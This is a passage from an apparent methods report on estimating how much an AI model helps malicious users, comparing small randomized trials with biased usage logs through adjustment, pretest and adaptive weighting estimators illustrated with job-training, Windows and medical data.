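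Other companies' models complicate the comparison between users and non-users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat actors may use different models at different stages of an operation. Analysts will give the logged model too much credit if an attacker also gets crucial help from a rival model. If the supposed non-users have a rival model, the comparison understates uplift over having no AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes how an operation can return after a ban, in which case analysts who count accounts would count the same people twice.

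These biases do not reliably cancel out, and nobody can work out their net direction from the logs alone.

### How skill alone can look like uplift

Suppose the model has no effect. Skilled people succeed 60% of the time and unskilled people 10% of the time, with or without it, but skilled people are more likely to use it.

| | With the model | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | 2,800 | 800 |
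| Successes among them | 1,680 (60%) | 480 (60%) |
| Unskilled people | 1,200 | 3,200 |
| Successes among them | 120 (10%) | 320 (10%) |
| Successes among all 4,000 | 1,800 (45%) | 800 (20%) |

The raw comparison gives an uplift of 25 points with a standard error of 1 point, the same as the log estimate in the running example. So an evaluator with only that estimate could not tell a very helpful model from a useless one that skilled people like.

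### Adjusting for recorded differences

If the logs record skill, analysts can remove this bias in several ways. One is to fit an outcome model, which uses each person's recorded characteristics to predict their chance of success with and without the AI model. Here it would predict 60% for a skilled person and 10% for an unskilled one in both conditions. Skilled people make up 45% of the 8,000, so the average prediction is 0.45 × 60 + 0.55 × 10 = 32.5% with or without the AI model, and the estimated uplift is zero.

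Propensity scores are another way to make this adjustment. A person's propensity score is the probability that someone with her recorded characteristics uses the model. In the table it is 2,800/3,600, or 78%, for skilled people and 1,200/4,400, or 27%, for unskilled people. Analysts can match users with non-users who have similar scores, or weight each person by one divided by the probability of the choice she made. Weighting counts an unskilled user about 3.7 times and a skilled user about 1.3 times, so the weighted users have the same mix of skill as the whole population. The weighted success rate is again 32.5% for both users and non-users.

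Doubly robust estimation combines the two methods. It starts with the outcome model's predictions and uses the propensity scores to correct their errors:

uplift = average of [m₁ − m₀ + A(Y − m₁)/e − (1 − A)(Y − m₀)/(1 − e)]

For each person, m₁ and m₀ are the predicted chances of success with and without the AI model, e is her propensity score, Y is 1 if she succeeded, and A is 1 if she used the AI model. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the outcome model or the propensity model is right. Suppose the outcome model ignores skill and predicts 45% for everyone with the AI model and 20% without it. With correct propensity scores, the correction subtracts 12.5 points from the first figure and adds 12.5 to the second, so both become 32.5%. If the outcome model is right and the propensity scores are wrong, the prediction errors average zero within each skill group, so the correction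 does too.

All these methods need overlap, meaning that every kind of person includes both users and non-users of the model. If the most determined attackers all use it, there are no comparable non-users. Analysts can drop such people from the data, a step called trimming, but the estimate then no longer applies to them, and they may be the people who matter most in a misuse evaluation.

The methods also assume that the logs record every important difference between users and non-users. Doubly robust estimation doesn't relax this assumption, because both of its models use the same recorded characteristics. If the logs don't record skill, every method applied to the table returns 25 points. If they include an indicator of skill that is right for 80% of people in each group, adjusting for it only lowers the apparent uplift to about 18 points.

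Skill and intent are both hard to record. Malicious users have good reason to conceal their intent. Analysts might infer users' skill from their prompts, but non-users write none, so the two groups could not be compared this way. Prompts may also reflect skill that users gained from the model, and adjusting for that skill can remove part of the model's real effect.

### Testing adjustment against randomized experiments

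Researchers can test whether adjustment works by applying it where a randomized experiment has already measured the effect. Robert LaLonde pioneered this approach in 1986 with a randomized job-training programme. He replaced its control group with people from national surveys and found that standard methods often failed to recover the experimental result.

*Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) repeated the exercise with modern methods. With non-participants from one survey, four methods estimated that the training raised earnings by between about $1,100 and $2,400, close to the experimental figure of $1,761. With non-participants from another survey, three methods gave about $1,000 and propensity score matching gave about −$1,300, against an experimental figure of $1,775. The choice of outside comparison group can therefore change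 the sign of an estimate.

Young and Dillon's main test is closer to the problem of usage logs. In December 2022, Microsoft turned on a new Windows feature for a random 2.6% of 435,170 devices. Over the same two weeks, they observed 445,286 similar devices whose owners could turn on the feature themselves, and 4.5% of these had it on. Those devices were in use about 42% longer than the others, a clear sign of selection.

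They examined the outcome the feature was meant to change and a more general measure of performance. Microsoft disguised both measures before releasing the data, so the general one has no meaningful unit.

| Estimated effect of the feature | General performance | Targeted outcome, points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized experiment | 0.210 | −43 |
| Opt-in devices, raw difference | 1.208 | −53 |
| Opt-in devices, after trimming and adjustment | 0.206 | −54 |

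For general performance, the raw difference was nearly six times the experimental effect, and adjustment removed almost all of the excess. Trimming alone, which dropped 32% of the devices, reduced the difference to 0.552. Adjustment clearly removed a large bias, but a moderate one could remain because both estimates are imprecise. The standard errors are 0.077 for the experiment and 0.056 for the adjusted estimate, so the 95% interval for the gap between them extends about 0.19 either way, nearly the size of the experimental effect.

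Adjustment did not improve the estimate for the targeted outcome, which remained 11 points too large even though the devices, recorded characteristics and methods were the same. Young and Dillon suspect that the standard characteristics Microsoft collects capture what drives general performance but miss something specific to this outcome. Misuse uplift looks more like the targeted outcome, because usage logs record characteristics such as country and type of task more readily than skill or intent.

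Without the experiment, an analyst would have had one warning, which was that the recorded characteristics predicted the targeted outcome barely better than chance among devices with the feature. Other common checks were falsely reassuring. One measures how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to reduce the estimated effect to zero. The confounder would have had to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both feature use and the outcome for the biased estimate, but only 1.3% for the accurate one. This check tests whether an effect exists, so a large estimate can easily pass it and still be the wrong size. Young and Dillon also compared the devices without the feature in the two samples and found no detectable difference on either outcome, but this comparison could not reveal what was unusual about the few people who had opted in.

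The choice of statistical model mattered too. Poorly tuned machine-learning models gave estimates of general performance as biased as the raw difference, and one model with default settings gave an effect of about −55 instead of 0.2. An evaluator should therefore choose the adjustment method before seeing the trial result. Otherwise she could try methods until the logs and the trial agree, and their agreement would no longer be evidence that the logs are unbiased.

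Adjustment did better at ranking groups of devices by effect size. For the targeted outcome, the opt-in data put the groups in the same order as the experiment, although they overstated the effect in every group. If usage logs behave similarly, they could help an evaluator decide which tasks or users to study in a trial, even when their estimates of uplift are badly biased.

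## How does a pretest estimator decide whether to use the logs?

A pretest estimator checks whether the trial and the logs disagree by more than chance would explain. If they do, it discards the logs; otherwise, it averages the two estimates, weighting each by its precision. In the running example, it keeps the logs and estimates uplift at 24.8 points, about twice the trial estimate. But with a trial of that size, the check would usually fail to detect even a 13-point bias in the logs.

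### Weighting by precision

Any weighted average of the trial estimate and the log estimate has the form T + wD, where w is the weight on the logs and D = L − T. If the two samples are independent, its variance is

(1 − w)² sT² + w² sL²

Moving weight to the logs shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The variance is smallest where its slope, −2(1 − w)sT² + 2w sL², equals zero, which gives

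w = sT² / (sT² + sL²)

In the example, w is 72.25/73.25, or 0.986. The pooled estimate is 12 + 0.986 × 13 = 24.8 points, and its standard error, sT × sL/sD, is 1.0. Lin and colleagues point out that if the logs are unbiased, no other weighted average of the two estimates is more precise.

If the logs are biased by b points, the pooled estimate is off by wb on average, which is 98.6% of the bias in this example. Its mean squared error is w sL² + w²b², compared with sT² for the trial alone. The two are equal when b = sD, so pooling beats the trial alone only when the log bias is smaller than sD, about 8.6 points here. But D itself has a standard error of 8.6 points, so it can't reliably show whether the bias is above or below sD.

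### The pretest rule

The usual pretest is a significance test of whether the log bias is zero. If it is, D varies around zero with standard deviation sD, and lands more than 1.96 sD from zero only 5% of the time. The rule is:

- If |D| is at most 1.96 sD, report T + wD.
- Otherwise, report T.

The cutoff in the example is 1.96 × 8.56, or 16.8 points. D is 13, so the test passes and the estimate is 24.8 points with a standard error of 1.0. That standard error is nominal, because it assumes unbiased logs and ignores the chance that the test would have failed.

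Suppose the log estimate had been 30 points instead of 25. D would be 18, the test would fail, and the rule would give 12 points, so a higher log estimate would have halved the reported uplift. The switch happens when L reaches about 28.8, where the reported uplift drops from 28.5 points to 12.

Small changes in the trial can have the same effect. With 14 successes in the model group instead of 15, the estimate would still be 24.8 points, but with 13 it would be 8. One volunteer's result could therefore change whether the evaluator reports a large or small uplift.

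### How often biased logs pass

Unbiased logs pass the test 95% of the time, by design. In the example, logs with a bias of 8.5 points pass about 83% of the time, and logs with a bias of 13 points pass about 67%. The bias would have to reach 24 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that the logs are unbiased. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks the logs are equally likely to have no bias or a bias of 13 points. If the logs pass, the probability that they have no bias rises from 50% to only 59%, because 0.95/(0.95 + 0.67) = 0.59.

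A larger trial makes the test more likely to detect bias in the logs. For an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 13 points (80% power), sD must be no more than 13/2.8, or 4.6 points. At the success rates in the example, that takes about 175 people per arm. Detecting a bias of 8.5 points with the same power takes about 435 per arm.

Biased logs are more likely to pass the pretest when the trial is smaller. With ten people per arm, logs with a 13-point bias would pass 89% of the time, and the pooled estimate would then give them even more weight. A developer who wants its logs accepted therefore has a reason to run a tiny trial. An evaluator who plans to use a pretest should require a minimum trial size, calculated from the smallest bias that would change the decision.

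### The older history of pretesting

*Pre-Test Estimation and Testing in Econometrics* (Giles and Giles, 1992) traces pretest estimation to Bancroft's *On Biases in Estimation Due to the Use of Preliminary Tests* (1944). Bancroft studied two common statistical practices, pooling two samples if a test found no difference in their variances and dropping a variable from a regression if its coefficient was not significant. In both cases a test decides which of two estimates to use, so the error of the final estimate differs from the error of always using either one. Bancroft derived the resulting bias exactly.

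Six years later, Paull (1950), in *On a Preliminary Test for Pooling Mean Squares*, examined the same practice in the analysis of variance. Preliminary tests at the 5% or 25% level often distorted the final test enough to lead to wrong conclusions. Paull recommended pooling two variance estimates only if their ratio was less than twice the median it would have if the variances were equal. In 1955 Huntsberger replaced the all-or-nothing choice with weights that depend on the size of the test statistic, which gave more control over the distortion from pooling.

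Giles and Giles explain that an evaluator can't avoid the problem with pretesting by testing the logs on half of the trial participants and estimating uplift from the other half. The split avoids using the same data twice, but chance still affects which estimator the test selects, so the final estimate is still a random mixture of the two. Splitting a trial of 100 people would also weaken both the test and the estimate. Giles and Giles still reject the common view that pretesting is always bad, since it can reduce error when the two sources nearly agree.

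### The elastic integrative estimator

Medical statisticians have developed a more elaborate pretest for combining a trial with patient records. *Elastic integrative analysis of randomised trial and real-world data for treatment heterogeneity* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) presents a four-step method for estimating how a treatment's effect varies between patients, which small trials estimate poorly.

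A pretest estimator first estimates the treatment effect from the trial alone. The effect can be a single number or a formula, such as a straight line relating the benefit of chemotherapy to tumour size.

Second, they subtract the fitted effect from the outcome of each treated patient in the outside records. If the fit is right, the result, H, stands in for how that patient would have done without treatment. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, H should then be unrelated to who got the treatment. An estimating equation expresses this condition:

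average of q × (H − μ) × (A − e) = 0

Here A is 1 for a treated patient and 0 for an untreated one, e is the propensity score, μ is the value of H expected from the patient's recorded characteristics, and q gives more weight to more informative patients. If treated patients were healthier to begin with, in ways that weren't recorded, H will still be better among them and the average will not be zero. In the running example, D is the 13-point lead that model users in the logs still have over non-users after the trial's 12 points are subtracted from their success rate.

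Third, they compare the average with the variation expected by chance, including the uncertainty in the trial's fit. For a single effect, the test statistic reduces to (D/sD)², which is 2.3 in the running example, below the 5% cutoff of 3.84.

Fourth, if the statistic is below the cutoff, they solve the estimating equation again with everyone's data to get the pooled estimate. Otherwise, they keep the estimate from the trial alone.

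This procedure needs individual records from both sources, whereas the simple pretest needs only two estimates and their standard errors. An outside evaluator may find the simple pretest easier to use, because a company might share an estimate from its logs but not its users' records.

A failed test doesn't show why the trial and the logs disagree. Yang and colleagues note that the cause may be confounding, or that the effect may differ between the two groups in ways the formula misses. The method treats the trial as correct in either case, even if real attackers resemble the people in the logs more than they resemble the volunteers.

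### Choosing the cutoff

There is no special reason to use the 5% level here. Lin and colleagues describe the level of a pretest as a tuning parameter that trades bias against variance. A strict test discards good logs too often, and a lenient one accepts bad logs. The best level depends on the bias in the logs, which is unknown.

Yang and colleagues choose the level from the data. They estimate the bias from the disagreement between the sources, calculate the mean squared error each level on a grid would produce if that estimate were exactly right, and use the level with the smallest error.

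For a single effect with normally distributed errors, the best level in this search is one that always pools if |D| is less than sD and one that never pools if |D| is greater than sD. The procedure is therefore equivalent to a pretest with a cutoff of 1 sD instead of 1.96 sD. An older study of pooling variances, *Estimation of variance after a preliminary test of homogeneity*, minimized average relative error and similarly found that the best cutoff for the test's variance ratio was one.

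In the running example, D is 1.5 times sD, so the data-driven choice discards the logs and reports 12 points. The conventional 5% test keeps them and reports 24.8 points. Treating D as the exact bias overstates the squared bias by sD² on average. Correcting for this raises the cutoff to 1.41 sD, or 12.1 points, but D still exceeds it, so the data-driven choice still discards the logs.

The table shows how each cutoff would perform in the running example over many repetitions. Using the trial alone gives a mean squared error of 72 at every level of bias.

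| Log bias, points | Chance of pooling, cutoff 1.96 sD | Mean squared error | Chance of pooling, cutoff 1 sD | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 21 | 68% | 58 |
| 3 | 94% | 31 | 65% | 62 |
| 8.5 | 83% | 90 | 48% | 80 |
| 13 | 67% | 146 | 30% | 90 |
| 20 | 35% | 175 | 9% | 86 |
| 30 | 6% | 108 | 0.6% | 74 |

The 5% test does very well when the logs are nearly unbiased. At a bias of 13 points, its error is twice that of the trial alone, because the logs still pass the test most of the time and their bias distorts the estimate. Very large biases add less error because the test usually rejects the logs. The lower cutoff limits the added error but loses most of the benefit of the logs. Yang and colleagues find the same pattern in their general theory, where a pretest's error starts below the trial's, rises above it at moderate bias, and then returns to it as the bias grows.

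As with the adjustment method, an evaluator should fix the cutoff, or the procedure that chooses it, before seeing the results. Yang and colleagues suggest that investigators who especially want to avoid bias should exclude the most lenient tests from the search.

### Simulations

In an earlier version of the work, under the same title, Yang, Zeng and Wang (2020) simulated trials of about 300 people and outside data on 1,000. The analysis could not use one characteristic that affected both treatment and outcome. The table gives results for the treatment effect in a person with average characteristics. Each error is a percentage of the mean squared error from the trial alone.

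| Strength of hidden confounding | Error if always pooled | Error of elastic estimator | Average test level chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3% | 10% | 0.13 |
| 0.29 | 6% | 14% | 0.15 |
| 0.51 | 26% | 31% | 0.33 |
| 0.89 | 142% | 51% | 0.82 |
| 2.69 | 1,289% | 78% | 0.88 |

As intended, the search chose stricter tests as confounding grew. But the comparison favors the elastic estimator, because the trial-alone figures came from a simpler analysis than the one this estimator uses when it discards the outside data. Some of its advantage under strong confounding therefore probably comes from a better analysis of the trial rather than from the outside data.

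The 2023 version used the same efficient analysis for both. It simulated about 620 trial participants and 2,000 people in the outside data, with ten levels of hidden confounding and 2,000 data sets at each level. The elastic estimator had the smallest mean squared error of the three methods at every level. The nominal 95% intervals from always pooling contained the true value about 94% of the time without confounding, 66% at a moderate level and 3% at the highest. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not reliably detect moderate confounding, where the elastic estimator kept a small bias.

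The theory in the same paper shows that a pretest can still do worse than a trial alone. The simulated logs and trials were also closer in precision than they would be in an uplift evaluation. Pooling made the intervals in the simulations about half as wide as the trial's, while in the running example it makes them less than an eighth as wide. A larger gap in precision increases both the possible gain and the possible damage.

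### Chemotherapy after lung-cancer surgery

Yang and colleagues applied the method to patients who had had an early-stage lung tumour removed. They asked whether chemotherapy after the operation helps, and for which tumour sizes. They used data on 319 patients from the only trial designed for this stage of the disease, 156 of whom had been randomly assigned to chemotherapy. They also used data on 15,166 similar patients from a national cancer registry, 4,263 of whom had received chemotherapy.

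The researchers estimated the change in the risk of death within three years for a patient with an average-sized tumour, and how that change varied with tumour size. Negative numbers mean fewer deaths.

| Data | Effect at average tumour size, points | Standard error | Change in effect per 1.72 cm of tumour, points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | −9.4 | 5.4 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| Registry | −7.6 | 0.85 | −2.9 | 0.9 |
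| Pooled | −7.6 | 0.83 | −2.6 | 0.9 |
| Elastic | −7.6 | 1.96 | −2.6 | 2.9 |

The test statistic was 1.9, well below the usual 5% cutoff of 6.0 for two quantities, so the method pooled the data. Its standard errors are larger than those of ordinary pooling because they allow for the pretest. Even so, its interval for the average effect, −11.5 to −3.7 points, excludes zero, while the trial's own interval, −20.2 to 1.5, does not. Yang and colleagues conclude that chemotherapy significantly helps patients with tumours between about 3.7 and 8.6 cm.

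The agreement between the two average effects is encouraging, but the test had little power here too. If the registry's whole 7.6-point benefit had been bias, a test of the average effect at the 5% level would still have failed to detect it about 72% of the time. Such a bias is plausible. Registry patients who received chemotherapy were 63.9 years old on average, compared with 69.4 for those who did not, and doctors may also have given it more often to patients who were fitter for their age. The analysis adjusted for age, sex, race, tumour size and cell type, but not for general fitness.

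The medical result also warrants caution because the 2020 and 2023 versions report identical estimates but describe different outcomes, cancer recurrence in 2020 and death in 2023.

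## How can the weight shift gradually from the logs to the trial?

A pretest estimator either pools the logs with the trial or discards them, so a small change in the data can halve the reported uplift. *Adaptive Combination of Conditional Average Treatment Effects* (Cheng and Cai, 2021) replaces this choice with a weight on the logs that falls as the logs and the trial give more different estimates. In the running example, the simplest version of this rule puts 30% of the weight on the logs and estimates uplift at 15.9 points, compared with 12 from the trial alone and 24.8 from the 5% pretest.

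### From an error formula to a weight

The combined estimate is again T + wD, where w is the weight on the logs. If the logs have a bias of b points, its mean squared error is

(1 − w)² sT² + w² sL² + w² b²

The last term is the squared bias from the logs. The error is smallest when

w = sT² / (sT² + sL² + b²)

If the logs have no bias, their weight is the precision weight of 0.986. A bias of 8.5 points, as large as the trial's standard error, roughly halves that weight.

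Nobody knows b, so Cheng and Cai put D in its place and multiply the squared discrepancy by a tuning constant, here called k:

w = sT² / (sT² + sL² + kD²)

Their method estimates effects that vary from person to person. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues show in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022) that it reduces to this formula when it estimates a single average effect. They also study the version with k = 1, which needs no tuning.

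With k = 1, the weight in the running example is 72.25/(72.25 + 1 + 169), or 0.30, and the estimate is 12 + 0.30 × 13 = 15.9 points. The table shows the results for other log estimates with the same trial.

| Log estimate, points | Weight on logs, k = 1 | Combined estimate | 5% pretest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.88 | 14.6 | 15.0 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 16.2 | 19.9 |
| 25 | 0.30 | 15.9 | 24.8 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 15.3 | 12 |
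| 40 | 0.08 | 14.4 | 12 |

As the log estimate increases, the combined estimate rises to a peak of 16.2 when D equals sD, then falls back toward the trial estimate. It stays within 4.2 points of the trial estimate, which is about half of the trial's standard error. A higher log estimate can therefore still lower the reported uplift, as with the pretest, but the decrease is small and gradual.

A single volunteer's result also changes the estimate less than it would with the pretest. With 14 successes in the model group instead of 15, the estimate would be 13.5 points, and with 13 it would be 11.2. The pretest estimate would fall from 24.8 points to 8.

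### Why k has to shrink, but slowly

Cheng and Cai make k shrink as the data grow. To see why, suppose the trial and the logs grow in proportion, so both variances shrink like 1/n, where n is the total number of people.

If the logs are biased, D converges to the bias. As long as k shrinks more slowly than 1/n, the variances become negligible relative to kD², and the weight on the logs goes to zero. If the logs are unbiased, D is only noise, and D² shrinks at the same 1/n rate as the variances. With k = 1, the penalty therefore never becomes negligible, and the weight keeps varying by chance however large the samples are. It averages about 0.65 and lies between 0.42 and 0.90 half the time. If k shrinks toward zero, the penalty does become negligible, and the weight settles at 0.986.

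Cheng and Cai set k = n^(−2β), and for a single average effect their theorem allows any β between 0 and ½. In one passage, they say that omitting the correction causes a problem when the observational estimate is unbiased. In a later passage, they warn that without it the weight may not reach zero when the estimate is biased, which would leave the combined estimate severely biased.

The formula supports only the first account. Oberst and colleagues prove that with k = 1 the weight on the logs still goes to zero when the logs are biased, and setting β to zero in Cheng and Cai's convergence rate gives the same result. The correction therefore improves efficiency when the logs are good, but it adds no protection against bad logs and weakens the existing protection in a finite sample.

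The theorem also leaves an evaluator with a single data set almost free to choose the estimate by choosing β. In the running example of 8,100 people, β = 0.1 gives k = 0.165 and an estimate of 21.3 points, while β = 0.25 gives k = 0.011 and an estimate of 24.5 points. Cheng and Cai report that choosing β by hand was difficult and that poor choices made the estimator perform badly.

Usage logs create a further problem, because n counts everyone in both sources. If the company supplied a hundred times as many logs with the same 25-point estimate, the combined estimate at β = 0.1 would rise from 21.3 to 23.3 points, even though the evaluator would not know much more about the bias. The theory assumes the trial remains a fixed share of the data, and Cheng and Cai leave the case of very unequal growth to future work. An evaluator who wants a shrinking k should tie it to the size of the trial,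 because the trial's size limits how well anyone can measure the bias.

### What different values of k cost

The next table gives the mean squared error over many repetitions of the running example, compared with 72 for the trial alone.

| Log bias, points | 5% pretest | k = 1 | k = 0.165 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 34 | 9 |
| 3 | 31 | 38 | 14 |
| 8.5 | 90 | 57 | 49 |
| 13 | 146 | 74 | 89 |
| 20 | 175 | 89 | 143 |
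| 30 | 108 | 87 | 172 |

With k = 1, the combination has a lower error than the trial alone until the bias reaches about 12 points. Its error is at most 25% higher than the trial's, at a bias of about 24 points. The smaller k gives a far lower error when the logs are good, but at a bias of 30 points its error is more than double the trial's.

Oberst and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with many combinations of sample size and variance. When the two estimates were independent, the version with k = 1 helped as long as the squared bias was below about twice sD², and its mean squared error never exceeded the trial's by more than 27%. They also prove that, for independent estimates with known variances, its mean squared error can't exceed 2.25 times the trial's, whatever the bias. This is because the logs can move the estimate by at most half of the trial's standard error, so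 the root-mean-square error is at most 1.5 times the trial's, and squaring 1.5 gives 2.25.

No value of k helps at every level of bias. Oberst and colleagues explain that, without outside knowledge of the bias, no rule for estimating a single quantity can always beat the unbiased estimate. Choosing k therefore means judging how biased the logs are likely to be.

### A penalty that can discard the logs

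The weight in the formula above gets close to zero but never reaches it. Cheng and Cai consider this a weakness, since some observational estimates are too biased to deserve any weight, and they prefer a second version. In the error formula, it replaces the penalty kw²D² with m|w|D², where m is another tuning constant. The best weight becomes

w = max(0, sT² − mD²/2) / (sT² + sL²)

In regression, this kind of squared penalty is called ridge, and an absolute-value penalty is called lasso. The squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so a tiny weight adds almost nothing to it. The absolute-value penalty rises by the same amount for each extra bit of weight, so once D is large enough, the penalty on even a tiny weight exceeds the benefit.

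With m = 1, the rule drops the logs when D exceeds 12.0 points. D is 13 in the running example, so the estimate is the trial's 12 points. With m = 0.5, the cutoff rises to 17, so the logs keep a weight of 0.41 and the estimate is 17.3. As D nears the cutoff, the estimate moves smoothly toward the trial's, unlike the estimate from a pretest.

The constant m must also shrink with the sample, again more slowly than 1/n. Under that condition, Cheng and Cai prove that the probability of discarding a biased observational estimate approaches one and that, if there is no bias, the weight converges to its most efficient value.

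### Estimates for different types of user

Cheng and Cai mainly want to estimate how an effect varies between people. In an uplift study, this might mean estimating uplift separately for people with little, moderate or extensive technical experience. Several methods average a trial estimate and an observational estimate for each type of person, with a weight that depends on the estimated bias. According to *Methods for Integrating Trials and Non-Experimental Data to Examine Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2023), each method estimates that bias differently.

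Cheng and Cai first give each person a score from the doubly robust formula. In the running example, the predicted success rates are 30% with the model and 18% without it, and the propensity score is one half. The 15 people who succeed with the model each score 1.52, the 35 who fail with it −0.48, the 9 who succeed without it −1.52 and the 41 who fail without it 0.48. These scores average 0.12, which is the trial estimate of 12 percentage points.

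To estimate uplift for one type of person, they average the scores of people near that type, giving closer matches more weight. They do this separately for the trial and the observational data. They also reweight one source to match the other's recorded characteristics, because the two estimates should describe the same population. Each type then gets its own w.

The scores can also be used to calculate how precise each estimate is. Subtracting 0.12 from a participant's score gives her influence function, which measures how far she pulls the estimate up or down. In the example, the squared influences add up to 71.5. Dividing by 100² gives a variance of 0.00715, and its square root is the same standard error as before, 8.5 points.

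Cheng and Cai use these influences to find w directly, choosing the value that minimizes the sum of squared influences on the combined estimate plus the penalty for disagreement. With no penalty, this gives the precision weight. w can be computed with an ordinary least-squares regression, even if some people contribute to both estimates.

*Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) points out that averaging finished estimates gives no way to select individual records. If only some of the people in the logs resemble the trial's volunteers, the whole log estimate loses weight, including the useful data from those who do.

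### Choosing the penalty by validation

Theory doesn't determine the size of the penalty, so Cheng and Cai choose it from the data. They split both sources into a training set and a validation set, then calculate the combined estimates on the training set under a range of penalties. They pick the penalty whose combined estimates come closest to the estimates from the trial participants alone in the validation set.

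They use one penalty for all types of people. They also rule out penalties that would discard the observational data for some types but keep it for others, because bias in one group is a reason to suspect bias in the rest. The same suspicion seems reasonable for usage logs, where one unrecorded trait, such as determination, could distort the estimates for every group.

Because the validation estimates are unbiased and their noise is independent of the training data, the noise adds the same amount, on average, to the apparent error of every penalty. In a single small trial, however, the noise can easily determine which penalty appears best.

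Suppose an evaluator splits the running trial into a training half and a validation half of 50 people each. Each half gives an estimate with a standard error of 12 points. In the simplest case, the evaluator chooses between the log estimate and the training half's estimate by picking whichever is closer to the validation half's estimate. If the logs are unbiased, the evaluator will pick the log estimate about 65% of the time. If the logs are biased by 13 points, the evaluator will still pick it about 43% of the time.

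Rotating the roles of the parts makes better use of the participants. Cheng and Cai suggest this for smaller data sets. *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation* divides the trial into thirds, one for fitting the outcome models, one for tuning and one for evaluation. It runs the analysis three times so that each third is used in every role, then averages the results. Each tuning step still depends on only a third of the trial, which would be about 17 people per arm in the running example.

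### Simulations

Cheng and Cai tested the absolute-value version on simulated data in which the true effect was zero for everyone. About 8% of the people were in the trial, so a training set of 1,000 had about 80 trial participants and 920 observational ones. In one scenario, the analysts had the right characteristics and the right models. In the other, they saw only distorted versions of the characteristics, so their adjustment failed.

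The errors below are root mean squared errors, averaged over types of people. The simulated outcome has a standard deviation of about 36.

| Models | Trial participants in training | Trial alone | Observational data alone | Combined | Bias of combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Correct | 800 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Wrong | 80 | 6.08 | 222.87 | 5.11 | −2.63 |
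| Wrong | 400 | 2.68 | 173.06 | 2.76 | −0.26 |
| Wrong | 800 | 2.00 | 586.80 | 2.05 | −0.17 |

With correct models and a small trial, combining the trial with the observational data cut the error by about two thirds. With wrong models it still helped slightly, although the observational estimates alone were useless, with a very large average error that came mostly from one end of the range of types. With larger trials the method nearly eliminated the bias, but its error was slightly higher than that of the trial alone.

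The small trial with wrong models is the most relevant case for uplift. For people in the middle of the range, the observational bias was −4.0, close in size to the trial's error of 4.4. The combined estimate kept about half of that bias. Its error was 3.7, lower than the trial's, but its nominal 95% intervals contained the truth only 65% of the time. Cheng and Cai checked coverage at five points, and it was between 65% and 71% at four of them and 95% at the fifth. With 800 trial participants, coverage was at least 94% at all five points.

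These results also depend on a large validation set, which an uplift evaluator won't have. Cheng and Cai tuned the penalty on a separate set of 20,000 people, including about 1,600 trial participants, twenty times as many as in the small training trial. They say the tuning needed a large validation set to work well.

An evaluator with those 1,600 extra participants could instead add them to the trial. In the table, a trial of 800 on its own was as accurate as the combination with a trial of 80 when the models were correct, and much more accurate when the models were wrong (2.00 against 5.11). The simulations therefore show that a well-tuned penalty can work, but they give little evidence about whether an evaluator could find one with a trial of 80 people.

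### Hormone therapy again

Cheng and Cai applied the method to the Women's Health Initiative, which ran an observational study alongside its hormone trial. They compared women taking combined estrogen and progestin with women taking no hormones. The outcome was a heart attack or death from coronary heart disease within five years. After exclusions, they had 9,825 women from the trial and 29,260 from the observational cohort.

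The trial and the cohort estimated effects in opposite directions. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which women in the two groups develop the disease, was 1.225 in the trial and 0.750 in the cohort, even after adjustment for characteristics such as age, smoking and body mass index. Neither result was quite significant on its own (p = 0.081 and p = 0.052). But the p-values imply that the two ratios differ by about 2.6 standard errors on a logarithmic scale, so a 5% pretest would have ruled out pooling them. The formula with k = 1 would have given the cohort about 5% of the weight.

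Cheng and Cai ranked the women by the predicted effect of the therapy on their risk and estimated the effect at each rank, using 20% of the data for training and 80% for validation. In validation, the estimated error rose with the penalty, so they chose almost no penalty. The weights were then close to precision weights, and they exceeded 0.9 for women between roughly the 10th and 50th percentiles. The combined estimates suggested a mild protective effect for women with low scores and an uncertain or harmful effect for those with high scores.

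Cheng and Cai attribute the lower weights at high scores to greater disagreement between the trial and the cohort. But with almost no penalty, disagreement hardly affects the weights, so the pattern more likely reflects how precise the two estimates were.

The cohort may really have been informative for women with low scores, and the overall hazard ratios don't rule this out. But heart disease within five years is rare, so the trial estimates for narrow groups of women are very noisy, which makes borrowing from the cohort look attractive. Splitting the trial probably added to this, because estimates from a fifth of the trial are more than twice as noisy as estimates from all of it. A penalty that suits the training set may therefore be too lenient for the final analysis, which used everyone.

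Validation sometimes favours the experimental data over the observational data. *Cross-Validated Causal Inference* (2025) also tunes a weight by comparing estimates with experimental data. In an example without recorded characteristics, the procedure always gave the observational data a weight at or near zero.

Better study design may have done more than weighting to reconcile the hormone results. The commentary *Point* explains that in trials the therapy raised the risk of heart attack in the first years of use, which most of the established users in the observational studies had already passed. *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* (2005) accounted for confounding and the time since women started the therapy, and found rather similar hazard ratios in the trial and the cohort. Cheng and Cai limited the cohort to women with less than five years of current use,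 which reduces the mismatch in duration of use but doesn't remove it.

Usage logs can have the same problem if they mix experienced users with beginners while the trial recruits only beginners. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* recommends including only people who have not used the treatment for a set period beforehand. An analyst could similarly start each user's record at the first use of the model and compare the same number of weeks in both sources. It makes sense to do this before calculating D, because a weighting rule depends only on the size of the disagreement and can't correct its cause.

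### Using the rule with a small uplift trial

For a trial of around 100 people, the one-number formula with k = 1 is more practical than the full method. Like the simple pretest, it needs no individual records, and the evaluator can commit to it in advance. A smaller k would need a strong argument that the log bias is small.

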